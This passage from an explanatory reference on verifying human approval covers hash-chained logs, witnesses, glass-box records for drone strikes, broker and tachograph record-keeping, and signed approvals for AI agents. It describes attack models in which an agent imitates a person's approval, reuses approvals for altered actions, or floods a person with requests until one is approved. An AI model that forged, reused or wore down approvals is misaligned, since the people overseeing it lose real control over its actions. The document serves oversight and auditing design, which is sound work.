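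The design also doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Optical splitters, which only divide a beam of light, let the operator see exactly what the auditor receives. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it hard to send out the results of secret work, but wouldn't prevent the work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes the separate processor for enforcing rules on AI chips as a future project.

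Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical checks until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty.

### Checking that a person approves

These data-centre projects deal with chips, models and computing power, and none of them tests whether a person must approve an agent's actions. A signed certificate of the code a chip has run could in principle include the approval setting, but only if somebody decided to measure it.

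The closest work, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that lets an online service distinguish a person's approval from an agent's. It proves that this is impossible if every message between the person and the service passes through a computer that the agent controls, because the agent could imitate anything the person might send. A separate trusted device solves the problem if the agent either can't read what the device shows the person or can't forge what the person enters, and if the channel between the device and the service is similarly protected.

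The prototype, Countersign, uses a phone or a hardware wallet, a small device that stores cryptographic keys. To approve an action, the person presses a button or scans their fingerprint or face, and the device signs that particular action. The service can use the manufacturer's attestation to check that the key was created inside the device. If the key also can't be taken out, the person can't hand it to an agent and later blame the agent for the approval.

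The prototype proves that a person approved an action, but not that the person read it. It also leaves the service to decide which actions need approval, so a company that runs the service can still raise the limit. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a related system, which nobody has built yet, where certain requests from an agent would need a person's approval. The arrangement would depend on the hardware and cloud companies that vouch for the keys.

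The payment company's bank is probably the best place for such a check. The bank could refuse any payment above 1,000 dollars without a signature from a clerk's phone, regardless of which machine sent it or what the company's settings file contained. Customers would then have to trust the bank to keep its rule, but the bank wouldn't save any money by removing the company's clerks.

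## Can records prove afterwards that a person approved an action?

Records can prove that someone used a particular device to approve a particular action, and that nobody has changed the record since. It is harder to prove that no record is missing, and no record can prove that the person thought about the decision. An audit also comes too late to stop an unapproved payment, whereas a bank can stop one by requiring a clerk's signature first. But a company that expects an audit has more reason to keep its promise. An army that won't let inspectors read its software might still show them, months later, how it carried out an attack.

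### How a log becomes tamper-evident

An ordinary log is easy to falsify because whoever controls the file can edit it. In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it, so a change to one record affects every later one. Suppose the payment company logs three payments on Monday. The hashes below are again invented and shortened.

| Record | Payment and approval | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
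|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,200 to the printing firm, clerk A approved | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | $1,900 to the cleaning firm, nobody approved | 3fa1 | c80d |
| 3 | $7,500 to the landlord, clerk A approved | c80d | 62b9 |

On Tuesday, someone changes "nobody approved" in record 2 to "clerk B approved". The hash of record 2 becomes 9e47, but record 3 still contains the old hash, c80d, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. Whoever made the edit can hide it by replacing c80d with 9e47 in record 3, which changes the hash of record 3 to 15da. The chain is then consistent again, and nobody who sees only the log can detect the change.

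The company therefore has to send the latest hash to outsiders. If its auditor received 62b9 on Monday evening, a chain that ends in 15da can't be the original. Sending the hash takes almost no effort and doesn't reveal the payments. Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite the records made since the last hash was sent, so sending one every minute gives a forger much less time than sending one every evening.

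A hash chain also preserves false entries. If the tool wrote "clerk B approved" on Monday while clerk B was at lunch, the auditor will find that entry intact.

### Checking one record among a million

To check one record in a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later hash up to the one the company lodged. In a log of a million records, that could be nearly a million hashes. Checking is much faster with a hash tree. The log's software computes a hash of each record, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and repeats the pairing until only one hash remains. The company lodges this last hash, called the root.

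To check record 3 in a log of four, an auditor needs the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. From these and record 3, the auditor can compute the root and compare it with the lodged one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the check, so a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. The software can produce a similar short proof that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order.

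Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the web, uses such trees. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate to an impostor. When authorities have to log their certificates publicly, website owners can look for ones they never requested. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes building the logging into the certificate itself, partly to reduce the extra data that logging adds.

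Trees alone don't stop the log's operator from keeping two versions. The payment company could show its auditor a tree in which a clerk approved every payment and show its bank a different one, and both would pass every check. Independent witnesses prevent this by signing a tree's root only if that tree extends the last one they signed. Suppose there are five witnesses, and the auditor and the bank each require three signatures. Two conflicting versions would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

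Organisations that keep full copies of a log, called mirrors, can play a similar part. Benjamin (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, a post about the same draft, explains that if a certificate authority produced two versions of the log, each mirror would be locked to one of them.

### Records of attacks by remotely operated weapons

Inspectors can hardly confirm in advance that a drone won't attack by itself. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that states record every attack by a remotely operated weapon and let an international inspectorate check the records later. In their scheme, the army keeps the full records, and "glass boxes", whose hardware and software are public, keep only hashes and times. It works in this order:

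1. The control console records the video and other data that the operator saw, a camera view of the operator's hands and the console, and every command. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could be stored in physical keys that each of them must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. When the operator orders the attack, the console's glass box stores a hash of the records from just before the target was selected up to the order, together with the time. The hash and time together form a "use of force identifier".
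3. The weapon fires. Its own glass box detects this and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console's box sends its identifier to the weapon's box over the weapon's normal communications link, and the weapon's box stores that too.
5. Inspectors visit periodically, download the contents of both boxes, and check that the boxes work and that the army has installed them properly.
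6. If the inspectorate later asks for the original records of an attack, it computes their hashes and compares them with the ones it collected.

Until the last step, the inspectors have only hashes and times, so a spy who stole their whole database would learn nothing useful about tactics. Altmann says states could also send the codes through a secure channel between visits.

The times and the identifier link the console's record to the weapon's. If the console's box recorded the order at 14:03:07.2, the order could have caused a shot at 14:03:07.9 but not one at 14:03:06.8. The clocks therefore have to agree to within a fraction of a second. If the identifier is in the weapon's box, this console could communicate with this weapon at the time.

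In the 2013 version, inspectors could demand the originals when there was enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. In 2024, Altmann suggested they could also check attacks chosen at random. They would wait until the information no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. Grounds for suspicion could include reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the army plausibly has operators for. Random selection seems important because an autonomous attack at ordinary human speed might never look suspicious.

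### What the scheme leaves unsolved

A weapon that explodes on its target destroys its own glass box. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the evidence, but all of it then comes from equipment in one place, so inspectors lose the independent record from the weapon. Altmann says someone still has to work out the rules for these weapons. They matter a great deal because they include loitering munitions and many cheap drones.

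An enemy who shoots down an ordinary drone before the next inspection destroys its box too. Jamming can also leave a gap in the records. If the link fails just after an operator orders an attack, the identifier never reaches the weapon, and the record looks like that of a drone that attacked on its own. Inspectors would have to decide how many such gaps to excuse, and the more they excused, the easier it would be for an army to hide attacks that nobody approved.

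Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge it's difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. An army could stage an approval for the camera, and the hash would prove only that nobody had changed the video since. The scheme also covers only weapons that the state has registered. Altmann lists two other subjects for research: systematic study of ways to cheat, and how to treat automatic defences such as Phalanx, which a treaty would probably exempt.

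The scheme is still a proposal, and in 2024 Altmann listed developing and testing the boxes as future work. States could begin without a treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary they trust, which could later confirm that a released recording was authentic.

### Four claims about a record

An organisation that says it has "a complete audit trail of human approval" is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

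| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record is unaltered | A hash chain or tree, with the latest hash lodged outside | Someone entered false information in the first place |
| No record is missing | Counters at both ends, or actions that can't happen without a signed approval | The action took a route that nobody records |
| A particular person approved | A signature from a key locked inside that person's device | Someone else used the device, or its screen showed something different |
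| The person exercised judgement | Time spent, workload, and what the person could see | The person looked without thinking |

Cryptography almost settles the claim that a record is unaltered, but it helps much less with missing records.

### What happened to brokers' records

The SEC (1997) amended its Rule 17a-4 to let US brokers store records electronically in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". In October 2022, it added an alternative, which brokers have been able to use since January 2023. They may keep records on an ordinary system if it preserves an audit trail from which someone can recreate the original after a change or deletion. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), this trail must include every modification and deletion, when it happened, who made it where applicable, and anything else needed to authenticate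 the record. The audit trail is meant to make tampering detectable, whereas the older format makes records hard to tamper with in the first place.

The rule also used to require brokers to have an outside company that could download their records and promised to give regulators what they needed to download them too. Since the amendments, one of the broker's own executives can make a similar promise instead. This is cheaper, but it removes an outsider who could have noticed that something was missing.

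A rule against erasing records doesn't protect them if the software doesn't apply it. J.P. Morgan Securities permanently deleted about 47 million messages from the first four months of 2018, in about 8,700 mailboxes, according to NYU SEED's *Defendant Name*, a database entry on the SEC's June 2023 order. This happened because the bank's vendor "did not apply the default retention settings in a particular email domain", according to the order as quoted by NBC Chicago. A JPMorgan team discovered the loss in October 2019 while collecting emails for legal cases, and the bank told the SEC three months later. By then, regulators in at least twelve investigations had asked it for communications.

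Brokers' staff also did business outside the recorded systems, in messages that even a perfect archive of those systems would not have contained. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage admitted that employees had done business through personal texts, WhatsApp and private email, and agreed to pay $125 million, according to another entry in NYU SEED. From the 2022 fiscal year, the SEC brought 95 such cases against firms, with $2.3 billion in penalties.

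The SEC has since changed its view of these cases. In a statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it said that no direct harm to investors had been identified in them. That is a reasonable argument about the size of the fines, but investigators can't easily find harm in messages that nobody kept. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October, one of which would clarify or remove the vague test for which messages brokers must keep.

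### How to notice that a record is missing

The simplest method is to compare the number of approvals with the number of payments. The payment company's tool numbers every approval, and the bank numbers every payment it makes above 1,000 dollars. If the bank counts 400 payments on Monday and the tool counts 397 approvals, someone has to explain the other three payments. This works because the company doesn't control the bank's count.

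It's better still if the bank refuses to pay without a signed approval and keeps the signature with the payment. The company then can't lose or delete the approval without the bank noticing. The company could still send money through a second bank that doesn't require a signed approval, so the auditor also needs a list of all the company's accounts.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) applies to AI agents the idea of keeping a record at the other end. Today, the company that runs an agent usually writes the log of the agent's actions and can rewrite it. In Figuera's design, called Sello, the online service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log with independent witnesses. In tests on a laptop, each 467-byte receipt took about half a millisecond to create, so the computing required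 is no obstacle.

Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so the owner can't tell it from an agent that did nothing. A log could also return only ten of 20 matching receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Owners can reduce that risk by downloading the whole log or using several logs. A more basic problem is that services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The receipts also record what the agent did without requiring evidence that a person approved it.

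*Agent Authenticator*, the unbuilt design for managing agents' keys, combines several of these methods. Each request carries a counter that can only go up and the latest hash of the agent's record chain, so every service the agent uses holds part of the evidence. The software also sends signed "heartbeats". An administrator could switch off the recording, but the missing heartbeats would prove there had been a gap, though not what the agent did during it. Actions that need no key, such as editing a local file, leave weaker evidence because the software that runs the agent reports them itself.

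### Auditing a sample

An auditor with a complete list doesn't have to check all of it. The payment company makes 10,000 payments above its limit in 25 working days. Suppose 1 percent of them, or 100 payments, went out without a clerk's approval. Each payment the auditor picks at random has a 99 percent chance of having been approved, so the chance that all 300 payments in a random sample were approved is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent. The auditor therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unapproved payment by checking 3 percent of the list.

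The same sample is much less useful if violations are rare:

| Unapproved payments among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Over 99.9% | About 60 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Random sampling is good at detecting that a clerk has stopped reviewing payments or that someone has raised a threshold, but it can easily miss a single large theft, so the auditor should also check all of the largest payments. If the sample contains no unapproved payments, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the payments on the list are unapproved, but can't conclude that all of them were approved.

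All of these figures assume that the list is complete. If the company left the 100 unapproved payments out of its log, all 9,900 entries in the log have approvals, and no sample from it will reveal the missing payments. The auditor should get the list of payments from the bank, then ask the company for the approval of each payment in the sample. Auditors under the Digital Services Act also depend on where their list comes from.

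The auditor should pick the sample only after the company has lodged its latest hash, using random numbers that the company can't predict. Otherwise, staff could create the missing approvals for just those 300 payments.

### Signed approvals for AI agents

An approval in an ordinary log is a line of text that software writes, such as "approved by clerk A". A signed approval is stronger evidence because outsiders can check it with the clerk's public key. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined ten software systems for running AI agents and found that none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. They could measure whether an approval was tied to one exact action in eight of the systems, and four of those allowed the action to change after approval.

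European rules already require the code a customer enters for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues built a similar system for agents. A separate computer that the agent can't reach turns the agent's proposed action into a standard description and displays it on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs a hash of that description, and the computer carries out only the stored action. Each approval works once and expires.

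In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 further attack scenarios, the system stopped every attempt to reuse an approval or apply it to a different action. When approvals weren't tied to an action, every such attempt succeeded. Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 language models as automated reviewers. The models caught 30 percent of attacks when they saw the agent's description of its own action and 98 percent when they saw the system's description. With the system's description, they also refused 16 percent of similar but harmless actions, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

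The tests had no human participants, so the results don't show how often people would catch an attack. An agent that flooded a simulated person with requests still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials. The phone added no measurable protection compared with a trustworthy confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. But that screen produced no signature, so a company that wants to prove its approvals to outsiders would still have a reason to use the phone.

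A signature also doesn't prove what was on the screen. The secure part of a phone signs whatever the software sends it, without displaying it, so the auditor has to trust the software that drew the approval screen. Breckenridge and colleagues considered this when classifying devices for their own scheme. Codes sent by text or email failed, as did ordinary authenticator apps. Security keys without a screen also failed, because touching one proves that someone agreed to something but not what they saw. A bank's card reader passed only if its user didn't help the agent get around it.

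Their prototype, Countersign, passed its tests on an Android phone, an iPhone and a hardware wallet, each with attestation from its manufacturer. The iPhone version also depends on nobody having tampered with the phone's operating system. The tests showed that the signatures work on real devices, but not how people use them. A clerk could also hand the phone to a colleague, and only a fingerprint or face check at every approval would prevent this.

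Other proposals concern what the record should contain. *Agent Authenticator* marks each request to show whether a person had approved that specific action or the agent was acting under a general permission. This distinction would be useful in every system in this reference, because companies are tempted to count both as human approval. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, requires a signed receipt for refused and postponed actions as well as permitted ones. If a person made the decision, the receipt must include who they were, what they decided and when. That is more than the EU's AI Act requires for most high-risk systems.

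### Lorry drivers and their cards

People can falsify such records when they have a reason to, as the EU has found with tachographs, the devices in lorries that record driving and rest times. A digital tachograph identifies the driver by a personal card, and approved workshops calibrate and seal the device. Drivers and their employers can earn more if the record shows more rest than the driver took.

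A European Commission working paper (2011) listed four weaknesses: seals that didn't reliably reveal tampering, vulnerable encryption, misused driver cards, and fraudulent or negligent workshops. Better encryption would have fixed only the second. A card proves only that somebody inserted it, just as a signature from a clerk's phone proves only that somebody unlocked the phone. A dishonest workshop has the access it needs to defeat the seal.

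A later summary from the European Parliament reports that manipulation made up a growing share of the offences that officers detected at the roadside. Officers may have become better at finding it, but the Commission concluded that the EU needed a more tamper-proof device as soon as possible. New vehicles have needed a "smart" tachograph since June 2019. According to the Council of the EU, the second version also records border crossings automatically and the vehicle's position during loading. Inspectors can compare these records with the driving times. For example, if a lorry was in Lyon at noon and in Madrid that evening, a driver's card that shows it parked all afternoon must be wrong.

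According to EU Reporter, the deadline for replacing the first version of the smart tachograph with the second was August 2025. Vans above 2.5 tonnes in international transport have also needed one since July 2026. The EU therefore took well over a decade after the 2011 paper to get better devices into vehicles, even though it could make them compulsory.

The records would be of little use if nobody inspected them. According to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024), officers checked about 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside in 2021 and 2022, down from 4.11 million in the previous two years. Newer tachographs can also send signs of possible manipulation to officers by radio, which helps them choose which vehicles to stop, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024). Nobody carries out comparable checks on companies that promise that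 a person will approve their software's actions.

### Whether the person exercised judgement

An approval record can show that a person approved an action, but not that they reviewed it properly. In Anthropic's study, paid testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands. If they had signed each approval with a fingerprint, an auditor would have found that all 910 signatures were genuine.

Timing and workload records can sometimes prove that nobody reviewed a case properly. If one clerk signed 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, the average was at most 72 seconds each. If the company had promised five minutes per payment, the records alone show that it broke its promise. But a five-minute gap doesn't prove that the clerk read the invoice, because the clerk could have opened the payment, fetched a coffee and then approved it. More clerks may do this once they know that someone is timing them.

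Gubrud and Altmann try to define judgement more strictly for weapons. Under their definition, the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. They suggest the operator might have to take one clear action to select a target and another to attack it. The video in their scheme would help inspectors check whether the commander had the necessary information, but it couldn't show whether the commander used that information. A tired operator can also perform two actions by habit almost as easily as one.

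If the record preserves what the person saw, an auditor can at least have someone else repeat the decision. The payment company's auditor could give 100 past cases to an experienced clerk from another company, who would need a little over eight hours at five minutes each. If that clerk refused 20 payments that the company's clerks had approved, the company would have to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as an unrecorded phone call to the supplier.

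Planting bad payments among the real ones and counting how many the clerks catch gives better evidence, but only about the clerks' work as a whole. Even a high catch rate doesn't prove that clerk A read the printing firm's invoice before approving its 4,200-dollar payment on Monday.
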